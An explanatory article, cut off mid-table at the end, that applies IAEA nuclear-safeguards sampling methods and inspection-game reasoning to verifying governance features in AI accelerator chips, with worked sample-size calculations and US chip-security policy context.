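# Sampling and inspection games for checking AI chips: methods from nuclear safeguards

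## Why inspectors would test a sample of AI chips

Sampling inspection means testing some of the items in a declared stock and drawing a conclusion about all of them. Manufacturers use it for quality control, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses it on stocks of uranium and plutonium to verify that states keep civilian nuclear material out of weapons. An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspection in which the inspected party can cheat and plans its cheating around the inspector's methods. Game theorists developed these models largely for arms control and nuclear safeguards. The same mathematics applies to inspecting AI accelerators, the specialised processors that companies use to train and run AI models.

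Suppose a law or treaty requires every new accelerator to carry a device that records its use or reveals its location. A producer ships 10,000 accelerators and declares that all comply. The inspector has time and equipment to test a few hundred. Whether that is enough depends on how large a violation the inspector wants to catch and how the producer would hide it.

### Governance features and the law in December 2026

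A governance feature is hardware or firmware (the low-level software stored on a device) that an agreement requires in a chip. For example, a usage meter records how much computation the chip performs, a location check lets an outside party confirm roughly where the chip is, and a licence lock stops the chip from working without valid permission. Reuters reported in 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman, wanted US regulators to write rules for two such features, one to track chips after sale and the other to keep unlicensed chips from booting. An altered unit is a chip whose producer has deliberately left out, disabled or weakened the feature. The inspector checks compliance, and the inspectee is the party under inspection, which for new chips is the producer.

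As of early December 2026, no treaty or US statute requires AI chips to have a governance feature. The closest candidate is the Chip Security Act, a bill to curb the smuggling of American chips to China. It was introduced in May 2025, and the House Committee on Foreign Affairs approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Congressional leaders then agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed for this plan on 3 December, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). Neither chamber had yet voted on the final package.

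Even if the bill passes, it may not require anything new inside a chip. It defines a "chip security mechanism" broadly enough to include "periodic on-site audits or inventories", according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), a blog post whose author disclaims legal expertise but quotes the committee's text at length. The Commerce Department would have up to a year to require some mechanism for exported chips, and it could require only audits. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and signals by which a chip reports its location. The bill is even less likely to lead to a licence lock. Its text says it can't be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's function, such as a kill switch, according to CAIS Action Fund's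 *The Chip Security Act*, a fact sheet by supporters of the bill.

The wording could also change again. Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, a version offered for the House defence bill, starts with a government assessment of which mechanisms would work. The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Foster told MIT Technology Review, in an interview relayed by Newsroom America, that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could implement them. *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), a Congressional Budget Office cost estimate, puts the spending that Congress would have to appropriate at $12 million through 2031, which would not pay for testing chips in bulk. Meanwhile, Nvidia announced on 30 November that it is contractually requiring cloud companies outside the United States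 that rent out its chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

Smuggling shows that people in the chip trade will evade rules when the reward is large enough. According to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive conceded that computers with the company's chips have reached China illegally, but denied that Nvidia knowingly diverted any. Smugglers move finished chips, but a rule about what a chip must contain would create an opportunity for evasion earlier, at the factory. An inspection there has to work even against a producer who intends to cheat.

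### Chance faults and chosen ones

Ordinary quality control assumes that faults arise by chance. For example, a soldering machine drifts out of adjustment and a small fraction of the chips fail, without anyone choosing which ones. If every chip has the same independent chance of failure, an inspector can test three chips from the top of the box, because they are as likely to be faulty as any others.

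A producer who cheats decides how many chips to alter, which ones and when. If the producer knows that inspectors take chips from the top layer, it can put the altered ones at the bottom, and the inspectors will find nothing even if they test the whole top layer. The result would look like evidence of compliance, and a quality engineer who assumed that faults occur by chance would compute a reassuring confidence level from it.

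A small example shows what a random draw changes. The population, meaning all the declared items from which the inspector draws a sample, consists of 10 chips. The producer has altered 2 of them. The inspector tests 3, and judges each one only as good or defective, a procedure that statisticians call attribute sampling. Assume for now that the test never makes a mistake. If the inspector draws at random, the first chip is unaltered with probability 8/10, the second with probability 7/9 and the third with probability 6/8. The chance of missing both altered units is therefore

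8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 7/15, or about 47%.

This number is β, the chance that an inspection misses a violation of a stated size. The detection probability is 1 − β, which here is 8/15, or about 53%.

The chance of detection is 53% whichever 2 chips the producer altered. There are 120 ways to choose 3 chips out of 10, and 56 of them miss any given pair, wherever it sits in the box. Studying the packing list therefore doesn't help the producer avoid detection.

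No other way of choosing 3 chips can guarantee the inspector a higher detection probability than the uniform random draw. The producer has 45 pairs to choose from, and any 3 tested chips will include at least one member of exactly 24 of those pairs. Averaged over all pairs, every method of choosing 3 chips therefore has a detection probability of 24/45, or 8/15. A method that does better than 8/15 against some pairs must do worse against others, and a producer who knows the method will pick one of those others. The uniform random draw is thus the minimax plan, meaning that it minimizes the producer's best chance of escaping detection.

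Inspectors lose some of this protection if they draw their random sample from only part of the shipment. Suppose that the 10 chips come in two boxes of 5, and that the inspector, to avoid opening both, tosses a coin to choose a box and tests 3 random chips from it. If the producer has put one altered chip in each box, the detection probability is 60%. But the producer would put both in the same box. The inspector then opens the wrong box half the time, and the detection probability falls to 45%. Real shipments come in crates and pallets, so inspectors will often be tempted to take this shortcut.

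When inspectors draw the sample at random, the inspected party can still choose how many chips to alter. With 10 chips and 3 tests, the probabilities are as follows.

| Altered units among the 10 chips | Detection probability |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 2 | 53% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 83% |
| 5 | 92% |

A producer who wants to escape detection will alter only as many chips as the purpose requires. An inspector therefore has to specify the size of the violation before stating the probability of detecting it. The goal amount is the smallest violation that the inspection is designed to catch. If one altered chip would be harmless but two would matter, the goal amount is 2, and the plan above has a 53% chance of detecting a violation of that size. Whoever drafts an agreement on chips has to set the goal amount first.

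The producer's choice of timing needs a separate remedy. A random draw protects the inspector only if the producer has already committed to a list of chips (for instance, by serial number), cannot predict the draw, and cannot swap chips between the draw and the test. Rehman objects to the "periodic" audits in the Chip Security Act for a related reason, because a visit on a predictable date gives the holder time to move incriminating hardware off the site. Rehman proposes making inspections random or giving very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do.

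### How nuclear inspectors frame the same task

The IAEA has worked under these conditions for decades. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, obliges each member state without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all source and special fissionable material in its peaceful nuclear activities (IAEA 2002, *Safeguards Glossary*, 2001 edition). The state keeps accounts of its material and declares them. Inspectors check the declarations against the cylinders, drums and fuel assemblies on site.

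The stated objective of IAEA safeguards is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material" and the deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". A significant quantity, which the IAEA uses as its goal amount, is roughly the material that a state would need for one bomb. Detection is timely if it comes before the state could turn the material into a weapon. Because deterrence works through the risk of detection, the agency can accept sampling. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, a paper written largely by IAEA staff, concede that inspectors cannot verify every declared item with perfect sensitivity. Random sampling still puts a would-be cheat at risk of being caught, and the detection probability measures that risk. The agency calculates it before an inspection to find a sample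 size that reaches a target, and again afterwards to judge how effective the inspection was.

In nuclear safeguards, the counterpart of an altered unit is a "defective item", from which the state has removed material while overstating what remains. To catch it, the inspector must select the item and then recognise the defect. Bevill and colleagues calculate the probabilities of these two steps separately and then combine them. The same two steps apply to chips. Suppose that in the ten-chip example the test recognises an altered unit only half the time, perhaps because the producer has weakened a usage meter instead of removing it. The detection probability with 3 tests then drops from 53% to 28%.

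Nuclear inspectors usually sort items into strata, which are groups with similar physical and chemical characteristics, and sample each stratum separately. They can then use the same instruments and sampling plan for everything in a stratum. Large cylinders, for example, go in one stratum and small ones in another. For AI chips, a stratum might be all the chips of one model with the same firmware version.

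An example in the same paper, with invented but realistic numbers, shows how a diverter can exploit the divisions. A large enrichment plant holds 500 cylinders of enriched uranium, each declared to contain 60 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235. One significant quantity is 75 kg in this stratum, so a diverter must take from at least two cylinders. The inspectors measure 44 of the 500. If the diverter takes 37.5 kg from each of two cylinders, the loss is so large that any instrument would almost certainly detect it, but the inspectors have only about a 17% chance of selecting at least one of them.

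The plant also holds 700 cylinders of depleted uranium, but the diverter would need far more of this material, 20,000 kg, to make up a significant quantity. Bevill and colleagues searched for the mixture that is hardest to detect. In that mixture, the diverter takes almost all of one enriched cylinder, at an 8.8% risk of detection, and the remaining fifth of a significant quantity from the depleted stock, at a 2.6% risk. The inspectors' overall chance of finding anything is 11.2%. The agency usually plans each stratum as if the entire diversion came from it, which overstates the protection whenever a state can combine material from several strata. A chip producer could likewise spread altered units over several models, so an inspector needs a goal amount for the whole shipment as well as a plan for each model.

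In all these calculations, the IAEA assumes that the diverter picks the number of defective items that makes detection least likely, and it reports that worst case. This assumption is pessimistic, since a real diverter may not know the sampling plan or may not calculate the best number. But it means the reported figure does not depend on guesses about the diverter's skill.

An inspection can also accuse an inspectee who has complied. The chance of this is the false alarm probability, α. Suppose the producer of the ten chips is honest, but a manufacturing fault has left one chip with a location check that doesn't work. A random test of 3 chips will include the faulty one with probability 3/10, so an inspector who treats any missing feature as proof of cheating would have an α of 30%.

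Measurement error is the usual source of false alarms in nuclear inspections. Under the IAEA's procedure, a cylinder counts as defective if its measured content falls short of the declared value by more than three standard deviations of the instrument's error. If the errors are normally distributed, a cylinder that holds its declared content fails this test about once in 740 measurements, and an inspection that measures 44 such cylinders has about a 6% chance of at least one false alarm. A threshold of two standard deviations would detect smaller thefts but raise that chance to about 64%.

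## How the IAEA sets sample sizes at a uranium fuel plant

A fuel fabrication plant turns uranium powder into ceramic pellets for nuclear reactors. The powder arrives and the pellets leave in containers, while scrap, waste and sludge from the grinding machines accumulate. The operator records how much uranium each container holds. An inspector checking those records needs a rule for calculating how many containers to test, given a goal amount and an acceptable risk of failure.

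The IAEA (1982) published such a rule in a technical manual on statistics. Its main example is a simplified plant that receives 12,000 containers of powder, each holding 20 kg of low-enriched uranium. The goal amount is 1,500 kg, and the inspector accepts a 5% chance of missing a theft of that size. Under the rule, the inspector must test 470 containers. The agency still uses almost the same formula.

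### A single defect counts as detection

The test in this plan can be simple. The inspector might tip a container to feel whether it weighs roughly what the record says, or use a radiation meter to check that the uranium has about the right enrichment. Each container either passes or counts as a defect.

The acceptance number, c, is the number of defects in a sample that the inspector tolerates before raising an alarm. In the IAEA's plan, c is zero, so a single defect counts as detection. According to the manual, this keeps the sample small. An inspector who tolerated one defect would have to test about 740 of the 12,000 containers, instead of 470, to have the same chance of catching the same theft.

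Detection in this sense only starts an inquiry. The inspector could then test the whole stratum or let the operator correct the records before another inspection. According to the manual, the agency would most likely work out how the defect affects the plant's overall material balance.

A zero-acceptance plan works well only if honest records contain almost no gross errors. *Attributes Sampling* (Avenhaus and Canty, 1996) explicitly assumes that the differences inspectors look for are as obvious as those between boys and girls, which makes the false alarm probability zero. But innocent recording mistakes do happen, according to the manual. If clerks had made gross mistakes on just 12 of the 12,000 containers, a sample of 470 would have a 38% chance of including at least one of those 12.

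### Why the diverter empties as few containers as possible

A diverter who wants 1,500 kg can empty 75 containers or take a smaller amount from each of many more, but tampering with more containers makes the random sample more likely to include one of them. With 470 tests, a diverter who empties 75 containers escapes detection about 5% of the time. Taking half the contents of 150 containers yields the same 1,500 kg but reduces the chance of escape to about 0.25%, provided that the test can detect a half-empty container.

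The IAEA therefore plans against a diverter who empties just enough items to reach the goal amount, M. If each item holds an average amount x, the diverter must empty M/x items, or 75 in this case.

This reasoning depends on how well the test detects missing material. The manual suggests that tipping a container might reveal a loss only if more than half of the contents are gone. A diverter who takes 9 kg from each of 167 containers would collect 1,503 kg and pass every such test. To detect these smaller losses, inspectors measure a further sample with better instruments, which requires separate calculations.

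### Deriving the formula

Let N be the number of items in the stratum, D the number that the diverter has emptied and n the number that the inspector tests. The number of emptied items in a random sample follows the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement from a finite stock. The probability that the sample contains none of them is

β = C(N − D, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

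This expression is awkward to solve for n, but there is another way to write it. Any particular emptied container lies outside the sample with probability 1 − n/N. If it does, the inspector has in effect drawn the sample from the other N − 1 containers, so another emptied container also lies outside it with probability 1 − n/(N − 1). Continuing through all D emptied containers gives

β = (1 − n/N) × (1 − n/(N − 1)) × … × (1 − n/(N − D + 1)).

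For the earlier shipment of ten chips, with two altered and three tested, this gives 7/10 × 6/9 = 7/15, the same answer as before.

The factors get smaller from left to right, so the whole product is no larger than (1 − n/N)^D. An inspector who makes this upper bound equal to the acceptable β is therefore safe. Solving for n, with D = M/x, gives the IAEA's formula:

n = N(1 − β^(x/M)), rounded up to the next whole number.

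For the uranium powder, x/M is 20/1,500, or 1/75. The formula gives 12,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/75)) = 469.87, which rounds up to 470.

The manual's other example is a plant that makes fuel from mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. One stratum has 360 containers of powder, each with 0.375 kg of plutonium, and the goal amount is 8 kg. The formula gives 360 × (1 − 0.05^(0.375/8)) = 47.16, so the inspector tests 48 containers. This sample is much smaller than the one for uranium but a larger share of the stratum (13% instead of 4%). The share is larger because the diverter needs to empty only 22 containers instead of 75, and fewer emptied containers are harder to find.

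Under the formula, the sample grows in proportion to the stock when the goal amount stays fixed. If the uranium plant received 24,000 containers of powder, the inspector would have to test 940, because the same 75 empty containers would be hidden among twice as many full ones. In an opinion poll, by contrast, a sample of a thousand people estimates a percentage about as well for a large country as for a small one. An inspector would have the same advantage only if the goal amount were a fixed percentage of the stock.

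Certainty would require far more tests than a 95% chance of detection. To be sure of finding at least one of 75 empty containers, the inspector would have to test 11,926 of the 12,000, since any smaller sample could consist entirely of full ones.

### A theft spread over seven strata

The fuel plant has six strata besides the incoming powder. A diverter could take part of the 1,500 kg from each of several strata, which would lower the chance of detection within any one of them below 95%. The manual tests its plan against three such strategies. In the table, the sample sizes come from the formula with β = 0.05, and the strategy columns list the kilograms of uranium the diverter takes.

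| Stratum | Items | Uranium per item (kg) | Sample | Strategy 1 | Strategy 2 | Strategy 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming powder | 12,000 | 20 | 470 | 600 | 400 | 760 |
| Finished pellets | 47,760 | 5 | 475 | 600 | 1,000 | 220 |
| Solid waste | 2,770 | 0.4332 | 3 | 120 | 0 | 0 |
| Dirty scrap, opening stock | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 80 | 0 | 280 |
| Grinder sludge, opening stock | 800 | 5 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
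| Dirty scrap, closing stock | 1,800 | 4 | 15 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Grinder sludge, closing stock | 800 | 5 | 8 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| Total | 67,730 | | 994 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Probability of escape, as printed | | | | 0.0443 | 0.0494 | 0.0430 |

Under strategy 2, for example, the diverter escapes detection with probability 0.45 in the powder stratum, 0.14 in the pellet stratum and 0.81 in the closing stock of scrap. The whole theft goes undetected only if the diverter escapes detection in all three, and the product of these probabilities is 0.0494.

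The printed figures for strategies 1 and 3 contain a small error because the calculation uses 4 kg per container of grinder sludge instead of the 5 kg given in the manual's table. The corrected probabilities of escape are 0.0466 and 0.0485, which are still below 0.05.

The same limit holds however the diverter divides the theft among the strata. To prove this, let M_k be the amount the diverter takes from stratum k, with all the amounts adding up to M.

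1. The sample size in each stratum ensures that 1 − n_k/N_k is at most β^(x_k/M).
2. To take M_k from stratum k, the diverter must empty at least M_k/x_k items. The chance of escaping there is therefore at most β^(x_k/M) raised to the power M_k/x_k, which equals β^(M_k/M).
3. The inspector draws the samples independently, so the chance of escaping everywhere is at most the product of these terms. When the terms are multiplied, their exponents add up to (M_1 + M_2 + …)/M = 1, so the product is β.

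Each stolen kilogram multiplies the diverter's chance of escape by the same factor, β^(1/M), whichever stratum it comes from. The probabilities in the table fall slightly below 0.05 because the inspector rounds every sample size up. Rounding has the largest effect in the small strata. For solid waste, the formula gives 2.4 containers and the inspector tests 3.

This protection requires testing only 994 containers, or about 1.5% of the total. Nearly all of those tests are on powder and pellets, which contain more than 95% of the plant's uranium.

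### What game theory recommends

The manual's formula deals with one stratum at a time, while game theorists start from the conflict over the whole plant. The diverter chooses how to divide the theft among the strata. The solution is again a minimax plan, but the inspector now chooses how much testing to do in each stratum.

The manual takes its solution from earlier work by Rudolf Avenhaus, a specialist in the mathematics of safeguards who also helped to write the manual. If S is the total amount of uranium in all strata, the sample size for stratum k is

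n_k = N_k x_k × ln β / (S × ln(1 − M/S)).

The fuel plant's strata contain 502,400 kg in total, and the formula works out to about one test per 500 kg of declared uranium. It gives sample sizes of 479 containers of powder and 477 of pellets, while the simpler rule gives 470 and 475. The two methods give identical numbers for the five smaller strata after rounding.

The results are so close because both methods spread the risk of detection evenly over the uranium. In the minimax plan, a container's chance of selection is proportional to its contents, so inspectors are four times as likely to test a 20 kg container of powder as a 5 kg container of pellets. The diverter then gains nothing by choosing one over the other. The manual's formula has nearly the same effect because it makes each stolen kilogram equally risky for the diverter.

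The remaining difference comes from an approximation. Under the manual's formula, inspectors test a fraction 1 − e^(−a) of the stratum, where a = (x/M) × ln(1/β). Under the minimax formula, they test a fraction very close to a. When a is small, the minimax sample is larger by a fraction of about a/2. For the powder, a is 0.04, so the gap is about 2%, or 9 containers. For the pellets, a is 0.01, so the gap is about 0.5%, or 2 containers.

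The two formulas would give very different sample sizes if a single item held a large part of the goal amount. In the enrichment plant described by Bevill and colleagues, each cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60 kg of uranium-235, and the goal amount is 75 kg. With β at 0.05, inspectors using the manual's formula would measure 91% of the cylinders. The minimax formula would give a sample size larger than the number of cylinders, so it's a good approximation only for strata made up of many small items.

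The manual also considers a case in which measurements take more effort in some strata than in others. Once M and β are fixed, the sample sizes are practically the same as before. If the inspector tested fewer items in the strata that take more effort, a diverter would respond by stealing from those strata.

The IAEA concluded from these comparisons that inspectors could use either formula. The game-theoretic formula also gives the diverter's best strategy, which the manual describes as of no interest to the inspector.

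### Exact sample sizes

The formula replaces the exact hypergeometric probability with an upper bound, so it sometimes gives more tests than necessary. The manual also offers a more accurate version, which replaces N with N − (D − 1)/2, the average of the denominators in the exact product. This version gives 469 tests instead of 470 for the uranium powder, and 46 instead of 48 for the plutonium.

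Krieger and Burr later measured the error for the IAEA in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*. They found that in all cases relevant to safeguards, the exact sample size equals the agency's figure or is at most three items smaller. They consider the exact calculation only slightly more complicated and recommend it mainly where samples are expensive.

Using the exact calculation instead of the formula usually saves little work. *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds* (Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pond holding 2,500 used fuel assemblies, where inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 8 kg of plutonium. The formula gives 380 measurements with the slowest and most sensitive instrument, and the exact calculation gives 379. This saves about seven minutes in a campaign of more than fifty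 hours.

More importantly, the formula never gives a sample that is too small, as long as its assumptions hold. Wendelberger, a statistician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, warns in *Exact Sample Size for Special Nuclear Material Inventory Verification* (2022) that other approximations used in audits of nuclear material can produce samples that are too small, leaving the auditor with unfounded confidence in the result. The paper provides tables of exact values instead.

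### Containers of unequal mass

A more serious weakness is the assumption that all items in a stratum hold the same amount of material. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989), a paper from within the IAEA, calls this assumption "generally invalid to some extent". Jaech had been one of the main contributors to the 1982 manual.

When containers hold different amounts, a diverter can reduce the chance of detection by emptying the fullest ones. Suppose the 12,000 powder containers still average 20 kg, but half hold 30 kg and half hold 10 kg. An inspector who relies on the average tests 470 containers and expects a 95% chance of detecting the theft of 1,500 kg. But the diverter can take that amount by emptying only 50 of the 30 kg containers, and the detection probability falls to about 86%.

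The inspector can fix this by treating the two container sizes as separate strata, since the operator's records show which containers are supposed to be heavy. The formula then gives sample sizes of 349 for the 30 kg containers and 119 for the 10 kg containers. The total of 468 is slightly smaller than before, and the detection probability returns to 95% because more of the tests fall on the heavy containers, where a theft would be easiest.

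Jaech and Donoho begin with this kind of case, in which the weights cluster around a few values, and then derive adjusted sample sizes for more general patterns. When weights vary continuously, the items do not divide cleanly into groups by weight, so *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* (Norman, Krieger and Burr, 2017) treats the mass of each item as a random variable. The number of items that a diverter must empty and the sample size that the inspector needs are then also random. The paper uses the expected sample size to measure inspection effort and the expected detection probability to measure effectiveness.

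### What the agency does now

The 2022 edition of the IAEA's safeguards glossary still gives the 1982 formula as the basic one, but changes the exponent by rounding M/x up to a whole number. In the plutonium example M/x is 21.33, so a diverter who needs 8 kg from that stratum has to empty 22 containers. The revised formula therefore gives 46 tests instead of 48, which is closer to the exact answer of 45.

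Rounding makes sense when the whole theft comes from one stratum, but it weakens the proof that spreading the theft does not help the diverter. The proof requires the sample size to be based on the exact share of the goal amount that each item contains. For the enriched cylinders, M/x is 1.25, which rounds up to 2, so the formula assumes that the diverter must take material from two cylinders. But one cylinder already contains four-fifths of the goal amount, and the diverter could take the last fifth from another stratum. If the inspector sets the sample size in each stratum for a 5% chance of escape, and the other stratum consists of many small items, this diverter escapes about 12% of the time. This helps explain why Bevill and colleagues found that a mixed theft was the hardest to detect. Rounding makes almost no difference for items as small as the powder containers.

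The glossary also lists 20%, 50% and 90% as the detection probabilities that inspectors commonly aim for, which the agency calls the low, medium and high verification levels. The 95% in the 1982 examples is stricter than any of them. The formula gives the following sample sizes for the 12,000 containers of uranium powder.

| Target detection probability | Containers to test |
|---|---|
| 20% (low) | 36 |
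| 50% (medium) | 111 |
| 90% (high) | 363 |
| 95% (1982 example) | 470 |

The agency accepts a higher chance of missing a theft in states it considers more credible and in less sensitive facilities, according to *Investigation of Revised Sampling Method for on-site National Safeguards Inspection* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2022), a study from South Korea's nuclear control institute. Time is one reason not to demand a 90% detection probability everywhere. In the fuel pond that Krieger and colleagues analyse, an experienced inspector would need about 17 hours of measuring time alone to reach a detection probability of 50% and about 53 hours to reach 90%, which they regard as unrealistic.

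Lee and colleagues say the approximate formula survived because inspectors worked out sample sizes on site with hand-held calculators. They wrote a program that uses the exact hypergeometric distribution. For a stratum of uranium powder from a past fuel plant inspection, it gave smaller sample sizes than the IAEA's method. The agency has also been modernising its tools. *SAMPLAN*, by Bevill, Binner and Norman, describes a software toolkit that looks for the cheapest combination of quick on-site measurements and precise laboratory analyses that reaches the required detection probability.

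Zero acceptance also still applies, in the sense that detection means finding at least one defective item. The glossary now provides for a follow-up plan, in which inspectors calculate an additional sample after finding a defect in the original one.

Another assumption still in common use is that a diverter takes the same amount from every affected item. Krieger and colleagues describe a case this leaves out, in which a diverter removes 4 fuel pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 pins from each of 10 others. *Evaluating Safeguards Statistical Assumptions via Stochastic Simulation* (2021), a study by researchers from the IAEA and several American institutions, tested the assumption with simulated inspections and found "significant complexity" in how well measurements detect partial thefts. Inspectors may therefore fall short of the verification level they aim for.

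## How the IAEA looks for small discrepancies

The 470 tests on powder containers at the fuel plant guard against a diverter who empties some of them. A diverter could instead take a little from many. A theft of 1,500 kg spread evenly over all 12,000 containers removes 125 g from each, or about 0.6% of the contents. An inspector who tips such a container won't notice the loss, so every container in the sample will pass.

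But with this strategy, any random sample will include containers with missing uranium, so a few measurements can expose the theft if they are precise enough.

### Gross, partial and bias defects

The IAEA glossary distinguishes three sizes of defect. In a gross defect, all or most of the declared material is missing. In a partial defect, some fraction of it remains. In a bias defect, only a small fraction is missing, as if a chip's usage meter undercounted by 1%. An article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International matches instruments to these sizes.

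| Defect | Usual checks | Typical measurement uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Gross | Counting items, simple yes-or-no tests | Not applicable |
| Partial | Weighing, neutron counting, gamma-ray measurements | 1–10% for the radiation measurements |
| Bias | Chemical and physical analysis of samples in a laboratory | 0.1–1% |

The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) gives more recent figures for the uncertainties that inspectors and plant laboratories should achieve in normal working conditions. The target is 6.7% for a handheld gamma-ray monitor measuring uranium enrichment in a cylinder of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride, and 0.07% for a laboratory determining the uranium content of a pure compound by weighing. Electronic balances reach 0.03%, but weighing alone can't distinguish uranium from another powder of the same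 weight.

The accuracy of a laboratory result also depends on how well the sample represents the material. For uranium oxide pellets, the IAEA expects sampling to add an error of less than 0.1%. For dirty scrap, whose composition varies within a container, it expects a sampling error of 10%, so the laboratory's precision hardly matters.

### A precise instrument with a yes-or-no answer

In variables sampling, inspectors measure a quantity on each sampled item and compare the result with the declared value. They can then use each measurement only to decide whether the item passes or counts as a defect (the attributes mode), or combine the sizes of all the differences (the variables mode).

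The attributes mode deals with medium-sized thefts, which a crude test misses but a better instrument detects. The IAEA manual describes the crude test by a single number, γ, and assumes that the test always detects the loss of more than that fraction of an item's content and never detects a smaller loss. If the test is tipping a container, γ might be 0.5. For an instrument with a known error, the manual suggests setting γ to four standard deviations, so an error of 5% gives a γ of 0.20. A real instrument would also detect some smaller losses, but ignoring those detections errs on the side of a larger sample.

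The diverter's best response is to take just under the fraction γ from each container. The inspector can find the sample size for the precise instrument by replacing x with γx in the attribute formula:

n = N(1 − β^(γx/M)).

A better crude test reduces the number of precise measurements the inspector needs. For the uranium powder with γ = 0.20, the diverter takes 4 kg from each of 375 containers, and the inspector must precisely measure 96 of the 12,000. If tipping were the only crude test, the diverter could take 10 kg from each of 150 containers, and the inspector would need 238 precise measurements.

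The manual's second example is the store of 360 containers of mixed plutonium and uranium oxides. The crude test there misses only losses below 4% from a container, and the formula gives 2.02 measurements, which rounds up to 3. So few are enough because the diverter would have to tamper with every container. Even then, 4% of the store's plutonium is only 5.4 kg, so the rest of the 8 kg goal amount would have to come from elsewhere. The manual recommends a minimum of about three measurements per stratum anyway, because a single comparison provides little information.

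The proof that a diverter gains nothing by dividing a theft among strata also covers a mixture of gross and partial defects, but it requires the same β for every test in every stratum. In the manual's example, a diverter takes 60% of the goal amount through such defects. If β is 5% throughout, the detection probability is 83%. If the inspectors accept a β of 50% for one test in one large stratum, the diverter can take the whole 60% there, and the detection probability falls to 34%.

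### Adding up the differences

Suppose an instrument measures the uranium in a 20 kg container with a standard deviation of 1%, or 200 g. It can't reliably detect the loss of 125 g from a single container. However, if that much is stolen from each of many containers, the inspector can detect the loss by averaging enough measurements, because random errors in both directions largely cancel out while the thefts all lower the average.

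The D statistic uses this fact. Burr, Krieger and colleagues (2016), in *The impact of metrology study sample size on uncertainty*, write it as

D = N × (sum of declared minus measured values) / n,

where n is the number of measured items and N the number in the stratum. If 28 containers fall short by an average of 100 g, D is 12,000 × 0.1 kg, or 1,200 kg. This is an estimate of how much uranium is missing from the whole stratum.

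To calculate the sample size, let σ be the standard deviation of the difference for one item, including the errors of both the operator and the inspector. Let δ be the average loss per item that the inspector wants to detect. Assume for now that the errors are independent and normally distributed.

1. The average of n differences has a standard deviation of σ/√n. If nothing is missing, it varies around zero.
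2. The inspector raises an alarm if the average exceeds z_α × σ/√n. Here z_α is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds with probability α, for example 1.645 for 5%.
3. If a diverter has taken δ per item, the average varies around δ. It falls below the threshold with probability β if the threshold is z_β standard deviations below δ. This means that z_α × σ/√n = δ − z_β × σ/√n.
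4. Solving for n gives n = ((z_α + z_β)σ/δ)².

With α and β both at 5%, σ at 200 g and δ at 125 g, the formula gives 27.7, so the inspector needs 28 measurements. The sample grows quickly as the loss per item shrinks. If the stock doubled to 24,000 containers and the goal amount stayed at 1,500 kg, δ would fall to 62.5 g and the inspector would need 111 measurements, four times as many, whereas under the attribute formula the sample would double.

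The alarm threshold sets the trade-off between false alarms and missed thefts. The table shows three thresholds for the powder, and its last column gives the sample size that would bring β back to 5%.

| Average shortfall that triggers an alarm | False alarm probability (α) | Chance of missing 1,500 kg (β) with 28 measurements | Measurements needed for β = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62 g | 5% | 5% | 28 |
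| 88 g | 1% | 16% | 41 |
| 113 g | 0.13% | 38% | 56 |

The IAEA glossary says that α is generally small, for example 1%, because inspectors must investigate every alarm. The last row corresponds to a threshold of three standard deviations, which Burr and colleagues use for both D and single items.

A diverter may take different amounts from different containers, and D then depends more on which ones the inspector happens to measure. The IAEA manual allows for this by assuming that a theft could quadruple the random part of D's variance. In one version of its plan for the fuel plant, this assumption raises the sample from 15 measurements to 37.

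Even so, the D statistic usually needs fewer measurements than the attributes mode. With the manual's error estimates, 40 measurements in the whole fuel plant give a 95% chance of detecting an evenly spread theft of 1,500 kg, and only 8 of them are on powder. But if the diverter takes 4 kg from each of 375 powder containers, those 8 measurements have a 22% chance of including at least one of those containers. Under the manual, inspectors therefore calculate both sample sizes and use the larger, which is 96 for the powder.

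A diverter can also remove material without falsifying any records. The plant's books then show a loss, called "material unaccounted for" (MUF), which the diverter hopes will pass as measurement error. Inspectors can look for both kinds of theft at once by subtracting D from MUF, which gives their own estimate of what is missing. In the manual's example, a diverter takes 400 kg through small falsifications and lets another 500 kg appear as MUF. The combined test has an 84% chance of detecting this theft.

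### Errors that do not average out

The formula for n assumes that each measurement has its own independent error. But some errors are systematic, meaning they stay constant over a series of measurements. If a scale reads 0.2% too high, it does so for every container, and weighing more containers won't reduce the error. The operator's systematic errors matter as much as the inspector's, since D is the difference between their results.

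Burr and colleagues give the variance of D as

N² × (σ_R²/n + σ_S²),

where σ_R is the standard deviation of the random errors and σ_S that of the systematic ones. As n grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second stays the same.

The next table applies this to the powder, with a random error of 1%, an α of 5% and 1,500 kg spread evenly over the containers. It gives the detection probability for three sample sizes.

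| Systematic error | 28 measured | 96 measured | All 12,000 measured |
|---|---|---|---|
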